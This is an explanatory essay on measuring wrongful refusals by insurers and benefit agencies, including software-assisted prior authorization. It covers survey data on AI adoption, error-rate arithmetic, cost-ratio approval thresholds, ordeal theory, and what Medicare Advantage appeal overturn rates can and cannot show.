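# Measuring the harms of false denials by algorithmic gatekeepers

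## What counts as a false denial

Health insurers, pharmacies and benefit agencies decide whether people get treatment, payment, medicine or public money, and software now takes part in many of those decisions. Any person or system that approves or refuses such requests is a gatekeeper. A gatekeeper makes a false denial when it refuses a request that met the rules, and a false approval when it approves one that did not. A false approval usually leaves a record, because someone pays a bill that an auditor can inspect later. A false denial may leave no record beyond the refusal itself, because the patient goes without or pays out of pocket, and few refused people appeal.

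Medicare Advantage plans are private plans that cover more than half of the people on Medicare, the US public insurance mainly for those over 65. Their insurers ruled on 52.8 million requests for advance approval in 2024 and refused 4.1 million in full or in part, according to the health research group KFF in *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026). That figure doesn't show how many refusals were mistakes, because a refusal is a mistake only relative to some standard of the right answer, and people use several.

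### Four gates

Suppose a warehouse worker injures a knee and the doctor orders an MRI. The insurer requires prior authorization, meaning it must approve the service before the patient gets it. The doctor's office sends diagnosis codes and notes. The insurer compares them with its criteria and approves the scan, asks for more documents, approves part of the request, or refuses.

*Automation in Medicaid Prior Authorization* (2026) defines three kinds of software that can act as gatekeepers. The report is from MACPAC, the commission that advises Congress on Medicaid, the public insurance for people with low incomes. A rules-based algorithm follows if-then statements, such as approving a test if the patient has a certain diagnosis. Predictive AI uses patterns in past data to forecast an outcome, such as the probability that a request meets the criteria. Generative AI, which includes large language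 models, produces new text. The states and insurers that MACPAC interviewed relied mostly on fixed rules and used generative tools for tasks such as summarizing reviewers' notes.

Interviewees told MACPAC that their software either approves a request or refers it to a clinician, and that only people deny requests on medical grounds. One state lets its system automatically deny requests for administrative reasons, such as an incomplete request, and tells the doctor's office to resubmit. Interviewees had an incentive to describe their own systems favorably. A patient advocate told MACPAC that a coding error in one state's algorithm had led to denials for large numbers of people.

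The worker gets the scan, and the hospital bills the insurer. The insurer is now judging a claim for care already given, so a refusal leads to a bill rather than missed treatment. Fixed rules check that the patient is a member, that the plan covers the service and that the claim is not a duplicate. Predictive models can recommend approval or flag expensive claims for a human examiner. Refusals are much more common for these claims than in Medicare Advantage prior authorization. Insurers selling plans on HealthCare.gov, the federal marketplace for people who buy their own coverage, refused 85 million of 451 million in-network claims in 2024, or 19%, according to KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026).

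When a doctor prescribes a drug, the pharmacist sends a claim to a pharmacy benefit manager, the company that runs the insurer's drug coverage, and gets an answer while the patient waits at the counter. Most of the checks are fixed rules, such as whether the plan covers the drug, whether it is too early for a refill, and whether the patient has tried the cheaper drug that the plan requires first (step therapy). One insurer told regulators that its benefit manager also runs machine-learning models over every prior authorization request for a drug, and that a person makes any denial. Prior authorization applies to fewer than 4% of commercial prescription claims, according to the insurers' trade association's figures in Word & Brown's *Insurers Vow To Speed Up Prior Authorizations With AI, New Data Standards* (2025).

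The knee keeps the worker off the job, so the worker finally applies for Medicaid. Medicaid software mostly compares income and household size with fixed limits and tracks whether forms arrive on time. A 2025 law adds work requirements, and MACPAC wants a public plan for monitoring them to reduce losses of coverage, as The Dallas Express reported in *June 2026 MACPAC report urges transparent monitoring of Medicaid work rules* (2026). Someone who meets a work requirement but cannot document it may still lose coverage. AI has a peripheral role in this work. One state, for example, gives its caseworkers a chatbot that answers questions about the long-term care manual.

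### How much of this is AI

The most quoted figure is 84%, from *Health Insurance Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Survey Results* by the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), the organization of US state insurance regulators. Sixteen states surveyed large health insurers between October 2024 and January 2025, and 78 of the 93 that answered used AI somewhere in the business.

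The 84% figure counts AI used anywhere in the business, including marketing. The survey's definition of AI includes simple regression models but excludes scorecards that apply fixed rules. The figure therefore overstates the use of anything like a language model, and it doesn't measure the use of fixed rules, which make most of the gatekeeping decisions.

Eighteen of the 93 insurers (19%) had AI running in prior authorization, and 31 (a third) had it running in claims. Other sources report the prior authorization figure differently. *2025 Health Artificial Intelligence (AI)/Machine Learning (ML) Survey Analysis* (Humphreys, 2025), a memo by the Pennsylvania insurance commissioner who chaired the work, gives 29% because it counts only insurers that used or planned to use AI for prior authorization. *Toward Responsible AI in Health Insurance Decision-Making* (Mello, Trotsyuk and colleagues,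 2026) gives 37%, which matches the survey only if one adds the 16 insurers that expected to start within a year. The survey's own results are also not quite consistent, since 29 of the 76 insurers that sell individual plans reported a live system when asked about reviewing requests for approval. Somewhere between a fifth and two fifths of large insurers were probably using AI in prior authorization in early 2025.

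Models that recommend refusal were much rarer. Nine of the 76 insurers used, planned or were exploring AI to review requests for possible denial, and only four had it running. NAIC's executive summary says 12% of companies "use AI for denying prior authorizations," but that figure includes the five that were still doing research. One insurer stressed that its model could approve a request or pass it to a person, and was "NOT to deny authorizations." Language models were also rare, with seven insurers reporting them in prior authorization for individual plans and two in claims.

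These answers are almost two years old, and use has probably grown. Word & Brown reported that in August 2025 insurers told regulators they hoped to give 80% of approvals for complete files within minutes by 2027, up from about 20% at the time.

### False by what standard

If the insurer refuses the MRI, we can judge the refusal by the coverage rule, which depends on whether the request met the written criteria. We can also judge it by medical need, which depends on whether this patient's knee called for a scan, whatever the criteria are. People also judge by what happened later, so the refusal looks wise if the knee healed without the scan.

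An insurer can apply its coverage rule correctly and still deny a test the patient needs. *Accuracy Is Not Risk* (2026) works through a case in which a diagnostic model spreads its probability over several possible diagnoses for one patient, with 70% on acid reflux disease and muscle or bone pain combined. The risk calculated from the full list is 5.57%, and the insurer's rule approves the test. But a request normally reaches the insurer as a few diagnosis codes. If the insurer's system receives probabilities only for the coded diagnoses, the decision depends on which ones the doctor's office coded, and the insurer can deny a test that the full list would have justified.

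Other facts never reach the file. Tools that estimate when a patient can safely leave a rehabilitation hospital rarely have data on whether anyone at home can help, according to Stanford Health Policy's *When AI Algorithms Decide Whether Your Insurance Will Cover Your Care*.

A patient's later outcome is a poor standard for judging whether a single denial was correct. Some patients recover without care they were right to request, and others get worse after care that no reviewer would have denied. Nobody sees what would have happened to the same person under the other decision. Outcomes do matter a great deal for measuring harm across many people.

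Past decisions are an unreliable substitute for any of these, although insurers have millions of them on file. Mello and colleagues warn that training a model on an insurer's history treats its old denials as correct. If some of them were false, the model learns those mistakes, and a test against the same history scores the repeated mistakes as correct.

The coverage rule is the most workable standard, because an independent reviewer can check a file against written criteria and applying those criteria is the gatekeeper's job. Used without qualification, "false denial" therefore means a refusal of a request that met the rules. Those rules may be set outside the insurer. Since 2024, Medicare Advantage insurers may not apply criteria stricter than those of traditional Medicare, so a reviewer who follows an in-house guideline exactly can still issue a false denial. The standard has a serious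 weakness where the law lets insurers write their own criteria, because an insurer could reduce its false denials by making the criteria harsher, which would leave patients worse off.

### Refusals that records blur

Most refused claims involve no medical judgment at all. Among the reasons that HealthCare.gov insurers gave for refusing in-network claims in 2024, KFF found that 5% concerned medical necessity. Administrative problems made up 25%, excluded services 13%, and a missing prior authorization or referral 9%. The largest category, at 36%, was "other." (These are shares of reasons, and one claim can collect several.)

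A procedural denial is a refusal over a missing document or a missed interview or deadline, with no finding that the person is ineligible. Whether it is also a false denial depends on what was missing and why. Suppose an insurer covers an MRI only after six weeks of physical therapy. If a patient completed the therapy and the insurer overlooked the therapist's note, the denial is false. If the doctor's office forgot to attach the note, the insurer judged the file correctly, but a patient who qualified still went without the scan. Counting this second case as a false denial would blame the insurer for a mistake by the doctor's office, but leaving it out would hide a real loss. Reports should therefore list procedural denials separately, with an estimate of how many of the people denied would have qualified.

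A partial approval can include a false denial. In Medicare Advantage, 27% of denials in 2024 were partial. KFF gives the example of an insurer approving 10 of 14 therapy sessions. If the patient met the criteria for all 14, the insurer falsely denied four, even though a system that logs only "approved" or "denied" might record the case as an approval.

A count of false denials leaves out delays that end in approval. Federal rules that took effect in 2026 cut the time allowed for a standard decision in Medicaid managed care from 14 days to 7. A patient in pain may notice the difference, but neither wait is a denial. Any rate based on submitted requests also misses people whose requests were never submitted, because a doctor expected a refusal and prescribed something else or an applicant gave up on the form.

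### Counting the errors

Apart from those cases, each decision falls into one of four categories. In this field, "positive" usually means entitled, so a false denial is a false negative.

| | Request met the rules | Request did not meet the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Gatekeeper approves | Correct approval (true positive) | False approval (false positive) |
| Gatekeeper refuses | False denial (false negative) | Correct denial (true negative) |

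Fraud detection reverses the labels. A fraud model looks for fraud, so "positive" means suspicious, and a false positive is an honest claim that the model flagged. The false positive is therefore the error that hurts an eligible person. This confusion is common because fraud models are more widespread than coverage models. In the NAIC survey, 42 of the 93 insurers already used AI in fraud detection, compared with 18 in prior authorization. A vendor that advertises a low false positive rate may mean few wrong payments or few wrong refusals, so a buyer has to ask which.

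Now take 1,000 requests, of which 900 meet the rules, and two imaginary systems that each make 60 mistakes.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct approvals | 855 | 885 |
| False denials | 45 | 15 |
| False approvals | 15 | 45 |
| Correct denials | 85 | 55 |
| Accuracy | 94% | 94% |
| False denial rate | 5% | 1.7% |
| False share of denials | 35% | 21% |

Systems A and B have the same accuracy, but A wrongly refuses three times as many people as B. Which system is better depends on how harmful a wrongful refusal is compared with a wrongful approval.

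The last two rows divide the same false denials by different totals. The false denial rate divides them by all the requests that met the rules (45 of 900 for A), which gives the risk that a qualifying person is refused. The false share of denials divides them by all refusals (45 of 130), which gives the chance that a particular refusal was wrong. Confusing the two can mislead, because the false share changes with the mix of requests even when the system does not change. A refuses 5% of qualifying requests and 85% of the others. At those rates, if only 500 of the 1,000 requests qualified, A would issue 25 false denials among 450 refusals, a false share of about 6%. If 970 qualified, roughly two thirds of its refusals would be wrong.

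Overall scores also hide these errors in real tests. *OpenMTB-Audit* (2026) compared ways of using language models to check whether evidence supports cancer treatment recommendations, which are medical advice rather than coverage decisions. Two systems had similar overall safety scores, 90.1 and 92.4. The lower-scoring system, GPT-4o with a checklist in its prompt, identified none of the 60 recommendations that had partial support, while the other missed 6.7% of them. The paper calls the share missed "over-refusal," although 31 of GPT-4o's 60 errors were too lenient and 29 were too strict. It counts those 29 as false positives for the label "unsupported," the same reversal as in fraud detection.

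Insurers' new federal disclosures give the denial rate, but not the false denial rate or the false share. *Prior authorization denials vary widely among insurers, first-of-its-kind data shows* (Hughes, 2026) reports that denial rates for 2025 ranged from 2% to 25% across insurers. Systems A and B, at 13% and 7%, would both fall within that range. A high rate may come from a harsh insurer, or from one that requires approval only where it has real doubts. In Medicare Advantage in 2024, UnitedHealth handled 1.0 request per member and denied 12.8%, while Elevance handled 3.0 and denied 4.2%. These figures alone don't show which company denied more people who qualified. MACPAC reported that, as of June 2026, no study had compared wrongful denials with and without automation.

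## How to weigh a false denial against a false approval

In the 1,000-request example, systems A and B made 60 mistakes each. Choosing between them requires a judgment about how much worse one kind of mistake is than the other, and there is a standard way to turn that judgment into a decision rule. In medicine it goes back to *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980), which works out how probable a disease must be before a doctor should treat it or test for it. In machine learning the usual reference is *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001).

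### The approval threshold

Let p be the probability that a request meets the rules, judged from everything in the file. Call the cost of a false approval C_FA and the cost of a false denial C_FD, and let correct decisions cost nothing. An approval is a mistake with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FA. A refusal is a mistake with probability p, so its expected cost is p × C_FD. Elkan's principle is to choose the decision with the lower expected cost, which means approving when

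(1 − p) × C_FA < p × C_FD

or, after rearranging, when

p > C_FA / (C_FA + C_FD).

The right-hand side is the approval threshold. *Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) gives the same formula for any two-way classification.

The threshold depends only on how bad a false denial is relative to a false approval. If a false denial is r times as bad, the cost ratio is r and the threshold is 1 / (1 + r).

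| Cost ratio | Approve when the probability of entitlement exceeds |
|---|---|
| 1/9 | 90% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 4 | 20% |
| 5 | 17% |
| 49 | 2% |

Few gatekeepers state how bad they consider a false denial relative to a false approval, but the formula lets us infer this from any approval threshold. A gatekeeper that demands 90% certainty before approving treats a false denial as one ninth as bad as a false approval. Medical researchers infer patients' preferences in the same way. If a man would have a biopsy at a 20% risk of prostate cancer but not below it, he regards a missed cancer as four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy, according to *Extensions to decision curve analysis, a novel method for evaluating diagnostic tests* (2008).

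Lenders tend to treat a false approval as worse than a false denial. In a teaching example from scikit-learn, a widely used machine-learning library, accepting a bad credit risk costs five times as much as turning away a good one. A bank with those costs should lend only when an applicant has more than an 83% chance of being a good risk. An insurer that used the same ratio would be very strict with patients.

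The decision should also depend on the share of requests that qualify. In the 1,000-request example, 900 qualify, so a gatekeeper should assume a 90% chance that a request qualifies before opening the file. If a false denial is 5 times as harmful as a false approval, refusing makes sense only if the evidence in the file is at least 45 times as likely to come from someone who doesn't qualify as from someone who does. A gatekeeper that approved only requests with at least a 90% chance of qualifying would refuse any that looked even slightly worse than average.

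All of this requires calibrated probabilities, meaning that about 30% of the requests scored at 30% really do qualify. When the scores aren't that reliable, *Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* describes an alternative called thresholding: try many cutoffs on past cases with known answers and keep the one with the lowest total misclassification cost. Elkan recommends training a model on the data as they are and applying the costs afterwards to its probability estimates. A regulator or insurer can then change the cost ratio without retraining the model.

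One threshold for every service would be a mistake, since the harms of a wrong decision vary from request to request. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* explains that the threshold should be lower for more effective treatments. Pauker and Kassirer derived two thresholds, between which the doctor should gather more information. For an insurer, requests between the two thresholds would go to a clinician or back to the doctor's office for a missing note.

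### Pricing the two systems

If one false approval counts as one unit of harm and the cost ratio is 5, each false denial counts as five units. System A's 45 false denials and 15 false approvals then add up to 45 × 5 + 15 = 240 units. System B is equally accurate, but its 15 false denials and 45 false approvals add up to 15 × 5 + 45 = 120 units, half as much harm.

The ranking of A and B reverses at a ratio of 1 because they make the same number of mistakes. This ratio is less obvious when one system is more accurate. Suppose a system C makes 40 mistakes (35 false denials and 5 false approvals), for an accuracy of 96%. The table also includes a policy of approving everything, which makes 100 false approvals and no false denials.

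| Cost ratio | System A | System B | System C | Approve everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/9 | 20 | 47 | 9 | 100 |
| 1 | 60 | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| 2 | 105 | 75 | 75 | 100 |
| 5 | 240 | 120 | 180 | 100 |

C is the most accurate system, but it is worse than B when a false denial counts more than twice as much as a false approval. The threshold between two systems is the extra false approvals of one divided by the extra false denials of the other (here 40 / 20).

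At a ratio of 5, approving everything does less harm than any of the three systems. Medical researchers routinely make this kind of comparison. *A Parsimonious Machine Learning Model for Predicting Invasive Coronary Angiography Referral* (2026) compares using a model to choose which heart patients to send for an invasive test with sending all of them and with sending none. As a rule of thumb, a gatekeeper's refusals do more good than harm only if the share that are false is below the approval threshold. At a ratio of 5 that threshold is 17%, and 21% of B's refusals are false. B does less harm than approving everything only at ratios below about 3.7.

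The comparison assumes that the same 1,000 requests would arrive if nobody checked them, but removing the gate might attract more unqualified ones. If their number rose from 100 to more than 120, B would again be the better choice. Much of the argument for strict gates depends on their deterring unqualified requests.

### What belongs in each cost

For the warehouse worker with the injured knee, the harms of a false denial include further damage to the knee, lost wages, the price of the scan if the worker pays for it, and hours of phone calls. The relevant loss is the difference between the denied care and the next best option. Brot, Burn and colleagues (2024) found in *Rationing Medicine Through Bureaucracy* that when prior authorization kept Medicare patients off a drug, about half of them took a related drug, and so may have lost little, while the other half took none.

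Whether an error can be reversed also matters. An insurer that approves a drug by mistake can stop paying at the next renewal, but if it wrongly refuses a short course of rehabilitation, the period in which the treatment would have helped may be over by the time someone reverses the decision.

A false approval wastes money and can also hurt the patient, since unneeded surgery can cause complications and unneeded scans can lead to more unneeded tests. Brot and colleagues note that insurers impose some restrictions for safety, in cases where the patient and doctor may not know that a drug is unsuitable. For a dangerous drug, a false approval could do more harm than a false denial, which would put the cost ratio below 1. Approving a fraudulent claim may also encourage more fraud.

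False denials and false approvals also harm different people. Other members pay for a wasted $1,000 scan through premiums, or taxpayers do, and split among 100,000 members it comes to a cent each. Most of the harm of a false denial falls on one sick person and their family. Many people would count a large loss to one person as worse than an equal total spread thinly, which increases the weight of a false denial relative to a false approval.

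### Whose costs count

Suppose a $1,000 scan is worth $6,000 to a patient who qualifies and nothing to one who doesn't. A false approval costs society $1,000. A false denial saves $1,000 but loses $6,000 of benefit, so it costs society $5,000, five times as much as a false approval.

The costs are different for the insurer. A false approval still costs it $1,000, but a false denial saves it $1,000, less whatever it expects to spend on appeals, complaints and later treatment. If that comes to $300, the insurer gains $700 from each false denial and would do best financially to deny every request. It would have to expect each false denial to lead to $6,000 in such spending before its ratio of the two costs matched society's. Insurers approve most requests, so the law, their contracts and the fear of losing customers must influence them considerably.

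Critics think false denials don't count for enough. American Economic Liberties Project (2026), an advocacy group, published an account by the child of a UnitedHealth patient whose doctors had prescribed intensive rehabilitation after a leg amputation. The first denial cited the patient's cancer and apparently overlooked the amputation. The writer argues that shareholders benefit when the process is so hard that people give up. One family's story can't show how common this is, but the incentive it describes follows from the arithmetic above.

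Brot and colleagues note that an insurer may also restrict a drug to keep people who need it from joining the plan, or in return for rebates from a rival drug's maker. How contractors are paid can shift the ratio too, as in Medicare's WISeR pilot, where their income depends on the savings from refusals.

Methods for evaluating AI can make the same omission. In *Economic Evaluation of LLMs*, Zellinger and Thomson (2025) propose scoring language models in dollars, with a "price of error" equal to what the organization using the model would pay to avoid one mistake. For medical diagnosis, they take $500,000 as the cost of a malpractice suit and estimate that about one diagnostic error in 1,500 leads to a suit, which gives a price of $333 per error. That is a reasonable estimate of the cost to a hospital, but it leaves out the harm to patients from the other 1,499 errors. The method also puts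 a single price on every error, so it would rank systems A and B equal if they cost the same to run.

Patients and doctors also have skewed ratios. A fully insured patient pays almost nothing for a scan, so even a small benefit is reason enough to ask for it. The doctor doesn't pay for it either. Economists call this moral hazard, and it is why even a public insurer with no shareholders would want some kind of gate.

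### The case for a strict gate

Brot and colleagues give the best evidence for that view. They studied Medicare drug coverage for people with low incomes from 2007 to 2015. These patients paid almost nothing at the pharmacy, and Medicare assigned many of them at random to a private plan. Some plans required prior authorization for a given drug and others didn't, so the researchers could compare similar people in the same region and year who differed mainly in whether their plan required it.

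Prior authorization cut use of the drug by 26.9%. Using a model of drug demand, the researchers estimated that banning prior authorization would have raised drug spending by $96 per person per year, or 3.6%, and saved only $10 in paperwork. So prior authorization saved more than it cost to administer, at least for these drugs, contrary to a familiar complaint. The complaint would have been right if plans had required prior authorization for every drug, because the extra paperwork would then have cost more than the extra savings.

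The value of the drugs that patients went without is much less certain. Based on how similar patients responded to prices, the researchers estimated it at about $56 per person per year if the gates kept out the people who valued the drugs least, and about $207 if they kept out people at random. The gates would then produce a net gain of about $30 per person in the first case and a net loss of about $121 in the second. Willingness to pay is also an unreliable measure of medical value, since people skip some drugs that would do them good. The estimated effects on health were too imprecise to settle the matter.

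The study counts everyone the gatekeeper deterred, which isn't the same as counting false denials. Some of those patients didn't meet the criteria, and others did, but their doctors never sent in the form. Still, a gatekeeper's strictness affects who applies as well as who is approved.

A fixed budget can make a false approval at least as harmful as a false denial, which puts the ratio of false-denial harm to false-approval harm at 1 or lower. If a program has 100 home-care places, each place given to someone who doesn't qualify is unavailable to someone who does. The sensible method is then to rank the requests and approve from the top until the places run out, and *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation Practices* (2025) recommends different performance measures when approvals are limited this way. The argument is weaker for ordinary health insurance, where an extra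 approval raises next year's premiums a little instead of taking away another patient's scan.

### Burdens that sort applicants

A gate can also screen applicants without anyone reading their files. In *Targeting Transfers through Restrictions on Recipients*, Nichols and Zeckhauser (1982) showed how a pure nuisance, which they called an ordeal, can direct help to the people who would gain most from it. Suppose one applicant would gain 100 units of well-being from a benefit and another only 10, and the agency can't tell them apart. If applying takes effort equivalent to 11 units, the first would still gain 89 by applying, but the second would lose 1 and so wouldn't apply. Nichols and Zeckhauser thought that the tedious procedures of many welfare programs might serve this purpose.

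An ordeal, such as filling out a form, has an advantage over a fee because it doesn't automatically burden the poor more. Zeckhauser (2020), in *Strategic sorting*, argues that waiting times and similar ordeals discourage people from using heavily subsidized care that would do them little good.

As Nichols and Zeckhauser acknowledge, the argument depends on the burden being much heavier for impostors than for the people the program is meant to help. Suppose the applicant who would gain 100 is very ill, and the same form takes this person 101 units of effort but takes the healthy applicant only 9. The ordeal then screens out the ill applicant instead of the healthy one.

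Kleven and Kopczuk (2008), in *Transfer Program Complexity and the Take Up of Social Benefits*, model this trade-off for a government with a limited budget. The government can require more tests, such as interviews or medical opinions, each of which gives a noisy measure of the applicant's need. Extra tests reduce both false denials and false approvals among people who apply, but they also make applying more tiresome, so some eligible people never do. Kleven and Kopczuk group these people with false denials, because in both cases eligible people go without benefits.

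In Kleven and Kopczuk's model, the best program that isn't open to everyone is always highly complex. It is often generous on paper and relies on hassle to keep the less needy away. But the model's government wants only to bring as many poor people as possible up to a minimum income, and it counts applicants' wasted time only when that stops them applying. The paper mainly tries to explain why real programs look as they do, rather than to recommend them. Heavy screening also doesn't guarantee accuracy. Kleven and Kopczuk cite an estimated error rate in US disability insurance of about 60% for rejections and 20% for awards.

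In practice, burdens screen out the right people in some cases but not others. In Indiana, IBM took over welfare application processing in two thirds of counties, replacing local caseworkers with a remote, automated system. Wu and Meyer (2023), in *Certification and Recertification in Welfare Programs*, found that a year later enrollment had fallen by 15% in food assistance (SNAP), 24% in cash assistance and 4% in Medicaid. The new burdens screened out less needy people among new applicants, as the theory predicts, but needier people among those already enrolled, who had to renew. An average over both groups would have hidden this difference. Much of the Medicaid loss persisted after the automated system was gone.

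Unrath studied a reform that ended the quarterly reports SNAP households had to file. The reports had mostly pushed out households at low risk of going hungry, as defenders of ordeals would hope, but Unrath concluded that ending them still improved welfare overall. Screening out households with less need doesn't justify a requirement if it is a heavy burden on everyone who stays.

Brot and colleagues suggest that prior authorization may do better than welfare forms because the doctor fills in the paperwork and the form asks for relevant information. On that view, much of the benefit comes from the information. Software that completes forms for doctors would therefore remove most of the burden and, if it is accurate, still provide the information.

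Other objections would apply even if the sorting were perfect. In *Symposium*, an introduction to papers on the ethics of ordeals, Eyal and Herlitz (2020) point out that relatives often carry the burden, that long forms are harder for non-native speakers, and that prior authorization demoralizes doctors by pressing them to do less than their best for patients. They also ask whether it is ever proper to make people bear a burden to get something they are already entitled to.

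If you think saving money never justifies refusing someone who qualifies, you will distrust the cost ratio, which allows it when the savings are large enough. I find one version of this objection persuasive. The people who wrote the coverage rule already weighed the price of the service, so a gatekeeper that requires extra certainty to save money counts the savings twice. But if no amount of savings can justify a false denial, the ratio is infinite, the approval threshold is zero, and the gatekeeper has to approve everything. A more workable version caps the false denial rate at, say, 1% of people who qualify, and lets the gatekeeper save money only within that cap.

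### A scan refused on the likeliest diagnosis

A sensible threshold doesn't help if the gatekeeper compares it with the wrong number. The patient in *Accuracy Is Not Risk* has chest discomfort, and the doctor has requested a CT scan of the blood vessels. The insurer covers the scan if the risk of death or cardiac arrest within 30 days is at least 2%. The table shows how the full list of possible diagnoses gives this patient a risk of 5.57%. All the figures are hypothetical.

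| Cause | Probability | 30-day risk with this cause | Contribution to risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acid reflux disease | 52% | 0.1% | 0.05% |
| Muscle or bone pain | 18% | 0.1% | 0.02% |
| Acute coronary syndrome (reduced blood flow to the heart) | 18% | 15% | 2.70% |
| Pulmonary embolism (a clot in the lung) | 8% | 10% | 0.80% |
| Aortic dissection (a tear in the main artery) | 4% | 50% | 2.00% |
| Total | 100% | | 5.57% |

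The patient's risk is nearly three times the cutoff, so the insurer should approve the scan. But the request may include only one diagnosis code, and the most likely diagnosis is reflux. A rule that uses only the risk for reflux, 0.1%, would deny the scan. A test of diagnostic accuracy would not detect this problem, because reflux is the best single guess. Among 1,000 patients like this one, about 56 would die or have a cardiac arrest within a month, including 55 of the 300 with a serious cause.

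A rule can go wrong even when it accounts for every possible cause. Suppose the insurer approves the scan only if a serious cause is more likely than not. The three serious causes have a combined probability of 30%, so it refuses. By the threshold formula, a 50% cutoff treats missing a serious cause as no worse than an unneeded scan, although one of those causes is fatal or stops the heart in half of the people who have it. A 2% cutoff on the risk itself implies that a false denial is 49 times as bad as a false approval, but that figure is rough because a scan doesn't prevent every death.

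An incomplete list of diagnoses is easy to remedy. If the request names only reflux and muscle pain but also reports a 30% chance of other diagnoses, with risks between 10% and 50%, the insurer can calculate that the patient's overall risk is between 3.1% and 15.1%. Even the low end is above 2%, so the insurer can approve the request without knowing the other diagnoses.

*Accuracy Is Not Risk* also proposes an audit that needs no patient follow-up. The insurer runs the same files through both calculations, one using only the top diagnosis and the other using the full list, and counts how often the decisions differ in each direction. The count shows how many decisions depend on the shortcut, but finding out which of them were wrong takes outcome data and a judgment about how harmful each kind of error is.

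## Estimating how many denials are wrong from appeals and random re-review

Estimating how many denials are false requires judging some of them a second time. Appeals provide hundreds of thousands of second judgments a year, but only on denials that a patient or doctor chose to contest, and the insurer that issued the denial usually decides the appeal. In a random re-review, independent experts judge denials picked at random. They may review only a few hundred cases, but their sample also represents the denials that nobody contested.

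### Appeals in 2024 and 2025

Patients or their doctors appealed about 470,000 of the 4.1 million Medicare Advantage denials in 2024, or 11.5%, according to KFF. Insurers fully or partly reversed 80.7% of the appealed denials. The other 3.6 million denials were not appealed. The share appealed was up from 7.5% in 2019, and the overturn rate was above 80% in every year from 2019 to 2024.

Appeal and reversal rates differ widely among insurers. CVS members and their doctors appealed 19.9% of denials in 2024, while those at Kaiser, which mostly runs its own hospitals, appealed 1.6%. Kaiser reversed 51.0% of the denials it reconsidered, and Centene reversed 95.5%.

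The pattern is different in traditional Medicare, which requires prior authorization for only a short list of services with a history of overuse. In 2022, the last year with comparable figures, patients appealed 6.4% of denials and won 28.7% of those appeals. The success rate was 64% for medical equipment and 22% for certain outpatient hospital services, so an overall overturn rate depends heavily on which services patients request.

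A federal rule required insurers to publish their 2025 figures by the end of March 2026. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) reports overturn rates of 67% in Medicare Advantage, 47% in Medicaid managed care (private plans that states pay to cover people on Medicaid) and 43% in HealthCare.gov marketplace plans. The 67% and the 81% for 2024 come from different calculations, so the lower figure doesn't necessarily mean that Medicare Advantage insurers became much less willing to reverse their denials.

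The 2024 figure pools the appeals that all Medicare Advantage insurers reported to the government. The 2025 figure covers only standard (non-urgent) requests to the six largest insurers, whose published reports cover 69% of enrollment. The rule also let insurers publish percentages without counts, so KFF had to weight each insurer by its membership instead of its number of appeals.

The choice of weights can noticeably change an average denial rate. In 2024, UnitedHealth denied 12.8% of requests and Elevance denied 4.2%, but Elevance handled three times as many requests per member. If the two had equal membership, weighting by members would give an average denial rate of 8.5%, while pooling their requests would give 6.4%. Average overturn rates have the same problem. Kaiser reversed only 40% of appealed denials in 2025, and a membership-weighted average counts that rate for all of Kaiser's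 members, even though they have rarely appealed.

The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, also wants the 2025 percentage to combine internal appeals with outside reviews. It seems to have clarified this only in early 2026, so some insurers may have counted differently. It's impossible to tell how much of the 14-point gap reflects a real change without the counts, which CMS has proposed requiring insurers to report.

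### Refusals after a hospital stay

The figures above combine requests for wheelchairs, scans and surgery. In June 2026 the inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS OIG), which audits Medicare, published two studies covering only hospital patients whose doctors wanted to transfer them to another facility in June 2024. The studies used data from 19 insurers that together cover 86% of Medicare Advantage members.

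HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026) covers skilled nursing facilities, which provide short-term nursing and therapy. HHS OIG's companion study, *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care*, covers inpatient rehabilitation facilities, which offer intensive therapy after events such as strokes, and long-term care hospitals, which treat patients with several serious conditions. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026) compiles the appeal rates for all three facility types.

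| Facility requested | Requests denied | Denials appealed | Appealed denials overturned | Reversals per 100 requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled nursing facility | 12% | 18% | 95% | 2 |
| Inpatient rehabilitation facility | 54% | 31% | 43% | 7 |
| Long-term care hospital | 65% | 36% | 36% | 8 |

The last column is the product of the other three. Nursing facilities have by far the highest overturn rate, which drew most of the attention, but insurers reversed about four times as many denials per 100 requests for long-term care hospitals as for nursing facilities.

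Insurers' denial rates for nursing facilities ranged from 0.4% to 23%, and their overturn rates for rehabilitation ranged from 14% to 86%. They denied 40% of requests for skilled care for people who already lived in nursing homes, compared with 11% of requests for everyone else. According to LeadingAge's *New OIG Findings Underscore Barriers to SNF Care in Medicare Advantage*, some insurers thought these residents could return to their nursing homes and receive occasional skilled visits there. LeadingAge represents nonprofit providers of care for older people, which have an interest in these approvals.

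Half of the nursing-facility requests went through naviHealth, a UnitedHealth subsidiary that other insurers also hire. It denied 14% of them, compared with 11% when insurers decided in-house and 9% at other contractors. Insurers later overturned 97% of the naviHealth denials that patients appealed. That rate covers only appealed denials, so it doesn't measure how often naviHealth's algorithm is wrong, though LeadingAge used it that way. The "90% error rate" in a well-known lawsuit over naviHealth's software has the same limitation. The 97% also isn't unusual among insurers. The average was 95%, so if patients appealed naviHealth's denials about as often as everyone else's, the other reviewers' overturn rate must have been roughly 92%.

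### Why an overturn rate is not an error rate

Appealing takes time, and patients and doctors are more likely to do it when they expect to win. An overturn rate of 95% may therefore come from a small group of unusually strong cases. But people also differ in their ability to appeal. A patient with dementia and no family nearby may leave an obviously false denial uncontested, while a hospital with its own appeals staff contests denials that may be correct. The first effect raises the overturn rate above the share of all denials that are wrong, and the second lowers it. The overturn rate alone isn't enough to tell which effect is larger.

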